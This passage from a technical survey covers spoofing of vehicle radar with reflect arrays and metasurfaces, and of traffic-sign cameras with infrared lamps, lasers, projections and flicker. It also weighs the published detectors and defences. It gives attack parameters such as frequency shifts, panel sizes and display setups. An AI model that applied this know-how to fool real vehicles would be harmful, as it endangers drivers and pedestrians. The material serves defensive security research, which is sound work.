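where N is the number of neighbouring measurements and p is the tolerated probability of a false alarm. With 16 neighbours and a probability of one in 10,000, the factor is about 12. An echo 20 times as strong as the noise would pass. If interference doubled the noise, the same echo would need to be about 25 times as strong as the original noise, and the radar would miss it. Ordean and Garcia deliberately used noise in this way to remove real objects and make their false ones more convincing.

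### Surfaces that reshape the radar's own signal

An attacker can avoid most errors in frequency and timing by reflecting the radar's own signal instead of generating a copy. *mmSpoof* (Vennam, Jain and colleagues, 2023) does this with a reflect array, a panel of small antennas that changes the signal while reflecting it. Mounted on a car in front of the victim, the array makes the victim's radar measure a false distance to that car.

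The panel can shift the signal's frequency by steadily rotating its phase. With a sweep of 30 MHz per microsecond, a shift of 2 MHz changes the measured distance by 10 m. At 77 GHz, a shift of about 5 kHz changes the measured speed by 10 m/s. Because the panel reflects the victim radar's own signal, the echo has the right sweep slope, keeps any random variation in phase or frequency, and stops when the radar stops transmitting. A challenge such as PyCRA's therefore does not detect the spoofing.

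A spoofing panel can easily reflect a signal as strong as the echo from a car. *Analysis and Detection of RIS-based Spoofing in Integrated Sensing and Communication (ISAC)* (Shui, Chou and colleagues, 2025) gives the radar cross-section of a flat surface of area S as 4πηS²/λ², where η is the share of power it reflects and λ is the wavelength. A panel 10 cm square that reflects all the power has a cross-section of about 80 m² at 77 GHz, several times that of an ordinary car.

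Echo power still gives some evidence of spoofing. The signal makes a real round trip, so its power follows the fourth-power law for the panel's true distance rather than its apparent one. If the panel approaches from 60 m to 30 m and always appears 10 m nearer, its echo grows 16-fold. The echo from a real object closing from 50 m to 20 m would grow 39-fold. The attacker could hide the difference by making the panel reflect less at first.

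A crude panel that only switches between two opposite phases also creates extra copies. It shifts part of the signal up in frequency and an equal part down, so a panel 60 m away with a 2 MHz shift would appear at both 50 and 70 m, with fainter copies at 30 and 90 m. Several objects in the same direction, spaced evenly around a real car, would be suspicious. A panel that can rotate the phase in finer steps produces fewer copies.

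### Detecting a reconfigurable surface

Larger programmable panels are called reconfigurable intelligent surfaces or metasurfaces. Mobile network engineers want to use them to steer signals around obstacles, and most research on detecting their misuse concerns future networks that also sense their surroundings. Shui and colleagues simulated a roadside unit in such a network that tracks a passing vehicle while a hidden surface adds a false echo.

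For the attack to work, the two echoes have to arrive at almost the same time. With a bandwidth of 500 MHz, the roadside unit can separate echoes 2 ns apart, a 30 cm difference in distance. The surface therefore has to delay its echo to match the vehicle's and keep adjusting the delay as the vehicle moves. Its maximum delay is 0.32 microseconds, so it can attack only vehicles up to 48 m farther from the unit than the surface is.

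Within these limits, the false echo changed the measured speed of a vehicle driving at 10 m/s to anything between −9.9 and 50 m/s, and shifted its direction by up to 11°. The simulated attacker also chose the errors so that the whole track looked physically possible. Shui and colleagues' detector, which learns logical rules that genuine tracks follow and checks for violations, had an accuracy of 74.17%.

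*Green Learning-Based Signal-Level Detection of RIS Spoofing Attacks in Vehicular ISAC Systems* (Chou, Shui and colleagues, 2026) gets better results by examining the signal before the unit turns it into a track. The simulated unit works at 28 GHz and has 32 receive antennas. It measures the vehicle every 10 ms for 1.5 seconds, and each of the 150 measurements gives a strength and phase at every antenna, for a total of 9,600 numbers.

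The detector reduces these numbers in three steps:

1. It finds the main patterns across the antennas, then the main patterns in how those change over time. This leaves 168 features.
2. For each feature, it tries many thresholds and measures how well the best one separates genuine signals from spoofed ones. It keeps the 15 most useful features.
3. It passes these to 100 small decision trees, whose combined output gives the probability of spoofing.

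The first step, reducing the 9,600 numbers to 168 features, improves accuracy the most. In tests with a 16-element surface, decision trees were right 64.58% of the time with all 9,600 numbers, 93.62% with the 168 features, and 93.82% with the best 15 features.

The size of the surface has a large effect on accuracy. The last column shows how well a detector trained only on 16 elements recognised other sizes:

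| Elements in the surface | Accuracy, trained on the same size | Accuracy, trained on 16 elements |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.69% | 71.82% |
| 16 | 93.82% | 93.82% |
| 32 | 99.33% | 97.07% |

The power of the false echo grows roughly with the square of the number of elements, so 32 elements produce an echo about 16 times as strong as eight do. A larger surface gives the attacker a wider choice of false speeds, but it also makes the attack easier to detect. An attacker who needs only a small error could use a small surface, where the detector is much less reliable.

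With 32 elements, the detection rate was 99.09% and the false-positive rate was 0.42%. Each decision covers 1.5 seconds, so a unit that tested one vehicle continuously would raise a false alarm about every six minutes. With ten vehicles in view, it would raise one about every 36 seconds.

The detector needs about 112,000 arithmetic operations per decision, compared with 69 million and 197 million for two recurrent neural networks of similar accuracy. Its measured energy use was between a fifth and an eleventh of theirs. The energy saving is proportionally much smaller because memory access and other software also consume power.

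These results all come from simulations with one vehicle and one surface. The surface was always in one of three positions, so the detector may have learned what a second echo from those places looks like. The results also don't transfer directly to a car radar, which moves and receives many echoes at once. In heavy noise, the older track-based detector became relatively more robust, and Chou and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors.

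### When the raw signal looks right

An attacker with a good enough metasurface could make even the raw signal look genuine. In *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that detect people's movements from changes in radio signals such as Wi-Fi. They recorded a real event, such as a person clapping, then used a neural network to find settings for a 256-element metasurface that would reproduce the event's effect on the signal.

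They compared this with an earlier attack that switches a surface between two settings. The earlier attack produced the right Doppler spectrum, so it would pass a detector that checked only speeds, but the switching left a rectangular pattern in the raw signal that natural movement does not produce. The new attack matched the recording in both the spectrum and the raw signal. When it had to reproduce only one antenna link at one frequency, its error was about 0.02% of the signal's energy, close to the 0.008% by which repeated measurements differed.

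Fooling many antennas at once was harder. With 16 links and a bandwidth of 160 MHz, the error for clapping rose to 0.2%, and the spoofed signal failed the group's test. The test set a limit that 99% of repeated genuine measurements fell within, and it rejected any signal that differed from the recording by more than that limit. Across all the group's experiments, the attack succeeded less often when the sensor had more links, a wider bandwidth or less noise.

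A real defender could not use such a strict test, because it requires knowing exactly what the genuine signal should be, and no two claps are identical. The less precise imitations can still work. Without direct access to the victim's signal, the group got a classifier to recognise the intended activity in 58% of cases using an extra antenna nearby, and in 34% using a copy of the setup in another room. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time, and the classifier correctly recognised 92% of genuine recordings.

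The surface could also imitate a stationary object. It copied the reflections of an irregular metal object and two cardboard sheets with metal tape, as measured by seven antennas. Each copy was more similar to its original than any two of the objects were to each other, even when the researchers moved the surface over a distance of 44 cm.

Faking a moving car to a car's radar would be considerably harder. The group's attack on movement sensing relies on the surroundings staying the same between preparation and attack, but in traffic the radar's view changes constantly. The surface was also close to the sensing devices.

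The measurements still suggest an advantage for radars with many antennas, wide bandwidth and low noise, provided they check that the signals agree across all their antennas. Kortz and colleagues also propose, but did not test, hopping to frequencies at which the surface does not work. Car radars can use the band from 76 to 81 GHz, so a surface that covered only part of it would leave some chirps unaltered.

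## Light, colour and flicker in camera images

A camera emits no signal, so software has no echo to check and must examine the incoming light. The light's colour, brightness and timing should be plausible for a real object, and so should the surface it seems to come from.

The camera often records the scene correctly even during an attack. If someone projects a pattern onto a stop sign, the sign reflects that light, and the error arises only when software misreads the sign. A test therefore has to detect light on a real sign that does not belong there.

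### Infrared light in a colour image

People see light with wavelengths up to about 760 nm, but camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light, from about 780 to 1,000 nm. Each pixel measures how much light arrives but not its wavelength, so the sensor has a red, green or blue filter over each pixel to record colour. These filters let some infrared light through, which is recorded as red, green or blue. *Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024) reports that infrared light usually appears purple, magenta or orange, depending on the camera.

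Most cameras have a cutoff filter that blocks infrared light before it reaches the sensor. Some car cameras are built without one to improve night vision. Makers seldom disclose which cameras lack the filter, but Sato and colleagues believe, based on an earlier study, that the Tesla Model 3's cameras are among them.

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, measured the colour shift by photographing traffic signs with and without an infrared lamp. The surrounding light ranged from 100 lux, like a dim room, to 6,000 lux, like an overcast day. They model the new value of each colour channel as

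C′ = C + ρR,

where C is the channel's value in ordinary light, R is the value of the red channel, and ρ is a factor measured separately for each channel. The red channel rose most, and the effect weakened as the surroundings got brighter.

Suppose ρ is 0.5 for red, 0.2 for green and 0.3 for blue. A white patch with a value of 120 in each channel becomes 180, 144 and 156, which is pink. A black letter with a value of 20 in each channel becomes 30, 24 and 26, and still looks black. A pink tint on only part of a sign is better evidence of spoofing than a tint over the whole image, which is weak evidence because a sunset can also cause it.

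### A test for magenta rims

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) attacked sign recognition with infrared lamps on a spinning blade in front of the sign. A camera without an infrared filter records the lamps as a bright disc or a pair of wedges, while a person sees only a nearly transparent fan. They tested the attack on a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign, 5 to 20 m from the camera.

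ResNet-50, a common image classifier, misclassified the stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance. ConvNeXt small misclassified it in 41% to 100% of frames. The speed limit sign was harder to attack from close up, and at 5 m neither network misclassified it in more than 17% of frames. With the lamps off and the blade still spinning, both networks classified both signs correctly in every frame. In tests from a car approaching at up to 10 km/h, seven networks misclassified between 23% and 98% of frames, depending on the network and the run.

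A cutoff filter stopped the attack completely in tests of the same type of sensor with and without one. Both networks misread every frame without the filter and read every frame correctly with it, with an average confidence of about 93%.

For cameras without a filter, the group proposes looking for a trace of colour. The middle of the disc is so bright that all three channels reach their maximum value of 255, so it looks white. Nearer the edge the light is weaker, and green drops below the maximum before red and blue do, which leaves a magenta rim. The software looks for this rim in three steps:

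1. It finds patches where all three channels are close to the maximum.
2. In the area around each patch, it counts how many pixels in each channel have one of the five highest values, normally 251 to 255.
3. It reports an attack if the counts for red and blue are both higher than the count for green.

Kühr and colleagues tested the software on more than 180,000 frames. It detected 99% of attacked frames for the stop sign at night but only 79% in brighter light. With smaller displays in front of the speed limit sign, it detected 66% of frames for a 10 cm display, 98% for a portable 15 cm one and 55% for a 20 cm one. Detection did not rise steadily with display size in these tests, although the group says it declines for smaller displays. The display's brightness may matter more, because the software examines only overexposed patches.

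The false positive rate was very low, at two in about 27,000 normal frames, but the frames came from the same few test scenes. Each clip lasted 30 seconds, so at 30 frames a second, 30 clips would supply all 27,000 frames. A city street at night contains many more kinds of bright light. For example, some white LED street lamps turn purple when their coating fails and might produce a similar rim.

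The test also has to be adapted to each sensor. Sato and colleagues used a different camera, in which infrared light looked orange by day and light purple at night. Orange contains more green than blue, so a rule that requires both red and blue to exceed green would not work for that camera in daylight.

An attacker could avoid the test by keeping the display too dim to overexpose the image, if a dim pattern still misled the classifier. An attacker could also use visible light. Kühr and colleagues built a version with coloured lamps, and its blue, cyan and magenta discs made the software misread the stop sign in every frame. A cutoff filter lets these colours through, and a cyan disc would also pass the colour test because it has more green than red. But people can see the light, which makes the attack easier to notice.

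### Laser grain and extra shapes

An infrared laser leaves a different trace, a random grain of bright and dark spots called speckle. The laser's light waves are in step, so when a rough surface scatters them, they reinforce each other at some points and cancel at others. When Sato and colleagues shone such a laser onto traffic signs, sign-recognition software in a car driving at up to 13 km/h misread at least 80% of frames.

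The detector first selects the parts of the sign that have the false colours previously measured for that camera. It then keeps only the fine detail, where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. If fine detail makes up more than 1% of a selected region, the detector reports an attack.

The grain exists only because the light comes from a laser. Zimmer and colleagues projected an infrared pattern with an ordinary lamp, whose light waves are out of step and produce no strong speckle. Their pattern could also make the software mistake one sign for a particular other sign, such as a stop sign for a speed limit. In a car moving at up to 30 km/h, the attack succeeded in 80% to 99% of frames.

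Checking for sudden changes between frames would not help much against this attack, because in one recording the software gave the same wrong reading in 162 of 163 frames. In simulation, blurring the image or training the classifier on attacked images reduced the attack's success rate from 95% to between 62% and 68%.

Zimmer and colleagues therefore detect the attack by counting shapes. A normal sign has a border and a few letters or symbols, which the projected pattern breaks into many more pieces. The detector uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that outlines every object or region in an image, and reports an attack if the number of outlines exceeds a threshold.

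The three detectors faced different attacks, so their results show only roughly how they compare:

| Detector | Evidence | Images tested | Attacks detected | Genuine images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kühr and colleagues | Magenta rim | Over 180,000 | 55–99% | 2 in about 27,000 |
| Sato and colleagues, day | Coloured grain | 150 | 96% | 2.7% |
| Sato and colleagues, night | Coloured grain | 150 | 92% | 6.7% |
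| Zimmer and colleagues, camera still | Number of shapes | 454 | 98% | 0% |
| Zimmer and colleagues, camera moving | Number of shapes | 1,634 | 75% | 3.4% |

The percentages for the laser test come from few images. The daytime false-positive rate of 2.7% is two errors in 75 genuine images, so the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 9%.

The results for shape counting are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same images they tested on. The best threshold was 22 shapes with a still camera and nine with a moving one, where many signs were farther away and appeared smaller. A car would therefore have to adjust the threshold to the size of the sign in the image. Stickers, snow, the shadows of leaves and the text on a genuine sign also add shapes.

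A low false-positive rate matters more here than a high detection rate, because a car's camera captures each sign many times. A sign in view for three seconds at 30 frames a second appears in 90 frames. A test that detects 55% of attacked frames would flag about 50 of them, while a false-positive rate of 3.4% would flag about three frames of a genuine sign. Software could safely wait for ten flagged frames before raising an alarm, unless something such as a sticker causes a false positive in every frame.

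A car that correctly detects an attack on a sign still needs to read the sign. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes SafeSign, a system that tries to repair the image. It combines several views of the sign to fill in the parts that false light has changed, without needing to know the type of light. In tests with infrared light, lasers, shadows and projectors, it raised average recognition accuracy by up to 54.8%.

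Repairing an image is risky when the altered part determines its meaning. Sato and colleagues note that changing the left side of the 3 can turn a 35 mph sign into an 85 mph one. If the light covers that part in every view, the software cannot determine which digit was there.

### What a cutoff filter costs

A cutoff filter is the most reliable of these defences because it does not have to recognise an attack. But it also blocks infrared light that helps a camera at night. Zimmer and colleagues note that infrared vision helps to detect things such as lane markings, and that fitting filters to cars already on the road would be expensive. They also tried covering the sign with a film that absorbs infrared light, but this made it considerably harder to recognise in ordinary light.

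Some security cameras use an infrared-blocking filter by day and move it aside at night. On a car, this would protect against daylight infrared attacks, which Sato and colleagues and Zimmer and colleagues both carried out at about 1,000 lux. It would not stop the spinning display, which works mainly at dawn or at night, when the filter would be moved aside.

A car with two forward cameras could instead have a filter on only one. The filtered camera could still read signs at night, because signs reflect headlights strongly, and the unfiltered one could detect pedestrians and lane markings. If the cameras read a sign differently, the car could use the filtered camera's reading, so an attacker would have to use visible light.

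Infrared lamps aimed straight into the lens can imitate traffic lights, and detecting them requires a different check. Sato and colleagues describe an earlier defence based on the glow that a real traffic light casts on the road, which a lamp pointed at the camera does not produce. This check does not work for painted signs, because they give off no light of their own.

### Projected signs and pedestrians

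In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Ben Nassi and colleagues showed that driver-assistance systems react to projected or displayed images of objects as if they were real. They call these images phantoms. When they projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road, a Tesla Model X braked from 18 to 14 mph. In another test, a stop sign appeared for half a second in an advertisement on a roadside screen, and the car stopped in the middle of the road. These results apply to the car's hardware and software at the time.

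The group's detector, GhostBusters, examines each sign that the car's software has found. It consists of four small neural networks, each of which receives only part of the evidence:

- The light network receives the brightness of each pixel without its colour. A projected sign often gives off more light than a painted one.
- The surface network receives the sign in full colour and looks for textures that do not belong on a sign, such as bricks or leaves.
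- The context network receives the surroundings with the sign blanked out, and judges whether a sign would be likely there.
- The depth network receives a map of how the image moves between frames.

The depth network relies on the fact that nearby things move across the image faster than distant ones. If a car drives straight ahead at speed v, a point at distance Z that appears x pixels from the centre of the image moves outwards at

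xv/Z

pixels per second. At 10 m/s, a sign 10 m ahead and 500 pixels from the centre moves 500 pixels a second, while a wall 30 m ahead in nearly the same direction moves 167. A sign projected onto the wall would move with the wall. However, so would a real sign screwed to it, and when the car stands still nothing moves at all.

A fifth network combines the internal values of the other four, rather than their verdicts, so it can take into account what led each network to flag a sign. In 90% of cases, at least one of the four verdicts differed from the others. The group used separate networks because a single network would tend to rely on the most obvious clue, brightness, and fail when an attacker corrected it.

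In the 2020 tests, GhostBusters detected 99.4% of phantoms with no false positives, compared with 97.6% for a single network trained on the same task. It took 1.2 ms per sign. When Nassi and colleagues used it to check the output of seven sign detectors, the attack's average success rate fell from about 90% to under 1%. When they digitally altered the images in eight ways designed to deceive the networks, the combined system was far more accurate than any of its four networks alone.

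The test set had 5,108 images. If half of them showed real signs, a detector with an actual false-positive rate of 0.1% would have about an 8% chance of producing no false positives. The group had also set the threshold so that there would be no false positives. The real signs all came from night-time drives through a city, and the phantoms were projected onto only nine surfaces, so the result is little evidence of how the detector would perform on signs in daylight or projections onto other materials.

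Later attacks have changed how real objects look instead of adding fake ones. *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a projection attack designed for the curved surfaces of vehicles and traffic cones, where a flat image would look distorted. In indoor tests with a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases in dim light.

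An altered cone or sign is in a sensible place and has real depth, so the context and depth networks would probably not flag it, which leaves the light and surface networks. An infrared pattern on a smooth sign would not have the texture of bricks or leaves, although its colour might look wrong. None of the three infrared studies reports testing GhostBusters.

A car's headlights are likely to wash out an image projected on the road directly ahead and reveal it as fake. They are much less likely to do so for an image at the height of a traffic sign, although Nassi and colleagues expected them to wash out projected signs. To avoid dazzling other drivers, European rules limit the light that headlights may cast on a sign 2 m high and 9 m away to about 22 lux. Zimmer and colleagues found that headlights had no significant effect on their attack at distances of 4 to 9 m.

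### Stripes from flickering light

Timing is another clue. In a rolling-shutter camera, where each row starts its exposure slightly after the one above, a fast-flickering light leaves stripes. If the rows start t seconds apart and each pair of light and dark stripes is n rows high, the light flickers with a period of

T = nt.

If a camera reads its rows 20 microseconds apart, stripes that repeat every 100 rows come from a light with a period of 2 ms, which flickers 500 times a second.

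An attacker can use this effect to mark a traffic sign with a pattern that people cannot see, as the title of *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) indicates.

As the car approaches, these flicker stripes stay the same height in the image, while painted stripes grow with the sign. The height of flicker stripes depends only on the light and the camera, so more of them fit on the sign as it grows. If the sign grows from 50 to 300 rows, a light flickering 500 times a second produces half a cycle across it at first and three cycles at the end.

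Flicker stripes also usually move between frames. At 30 frames a second, the same light goes through 16⅔ cycles per frame, so the stripes shift by two thirds of a cycle each time. An attacker who wanted the stripes to look painted would have to synchronise the light with the camera and slow the flicker as the car came closer.

Long exposures hide the evidence. A row that collects light for time e averages the flicker over that time. If the brightness rises and falls smoothly f times a second, the average reduces the contrast of the stripes by a factor of

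|sin(πfe)/(πfe)|.

When a light flickers 500 times a second, a 0.5 ms exposure keeps 90% of the stripes' contrast and a 3 ms exposure keeps 21%. A 10 ms exposure covers exactly five cycles, which removes the stripes. The test therefore works best in daylight, when exposures are short, though long exposures also weaken the attacker's pattern.

The spinning infrared display, by contrast, needs a camera exposure of at least one full turn to record the whole pattern, which would be 33 ms at 30 turns a second. If a camera occasionally took a much shorter exposure, it would record only a fragment of the disc, while a painted sign would only look darker. Many car cameras already combine long and short exposures to cope with bright scenes. Kühr and colleagues describe how the exposure changes the pattern but do not test occasional short exposures as a defence.

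### Lasers and innocent flicker

A laser aimed into the lens can disturb a chosen band of rows. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) explains that the laser adds light only to the rows being exposed while it is on, so the length of the pulse controls how much of the image it changes. For a pulse of length p, an exposure of length e and rows t apart, the number of affected rows is roughly

(p + e)/t.

With 20 microseconds between rows, a 0.2 ms pulse brightens 15 rows at an exposure of 0.1 ms and 260 rows at 5 ms. A bright band with sharp upper and lower edges that cuts across unrelated objects is therefore strong evidence of a short flash. Software could look for rows that brighten across most of their width from one frame to the next.

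However, a photographer's flash or the strobe lights on an emergency vehicle can produce the same kind of band as an attack. A car that discarded every frame with such a band might lose its camera view as an ambulance approached.

Regular flicker is even more common. Many LED lamps dim by switching on and off rapidly, and some electronic speed limit signs flicker too. Street lamps can pulse at twice the mains frequency, which is 100 times a second in Europe and 120 in North America. If a camera records 30 frames a second, a lamp pulsing 120 times a second completes exactly four cycles per frame, so the stripes stay in the same place. Stationary stripes therefore do not prove that anyone has synchronised a light with the camera.

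Comparing the sign with its surroundings would remove some of these false alarms. A flickering street lamp also puts stripes on the pole and the wall beside the sign, while an attacker's narrow beam may light only the sign. An electronic sign would still cause a false alarm, because only its own lamps flicker. The car would need to recognise from the rest of the image, or from a map, that the sign is electronic. A camera that exposes all rows at once avoids the stripes, but then they can't be used to detect an attack.

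### Interference that bypasses the lens

False image data can also enter through the camera's electronics. Zimmer and colleagues list electromagnetic interference as one known way to inject it, citing 2022 work by Köhler, Baker and Martinovic on CCD image sensors. Car cameras generally use CMOS sensors, so the CCD results may not apply to them.

The tests for false light would be unreliable here because the interference does not pass through the lens or the colour filters. It need not have a magenta rim or follow the shape of any surface. It would be better to check the pixels that many sensors keep covered at the edge of the chip to measure their own electrical background. No light reaches these pixels, so a sudden signal in them would suggest interference, much as a signal in a dummy sensor could for lidar.

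This check would work only if the interference also reached the covered pixels. The sensor reads its pixels one after another, so an attacker who could time the interference precisely might pause it while the sensor read the covered ones. Heat also raises the background level, though usually more slowly than an attack would, so the software would have to look for sudden changes.
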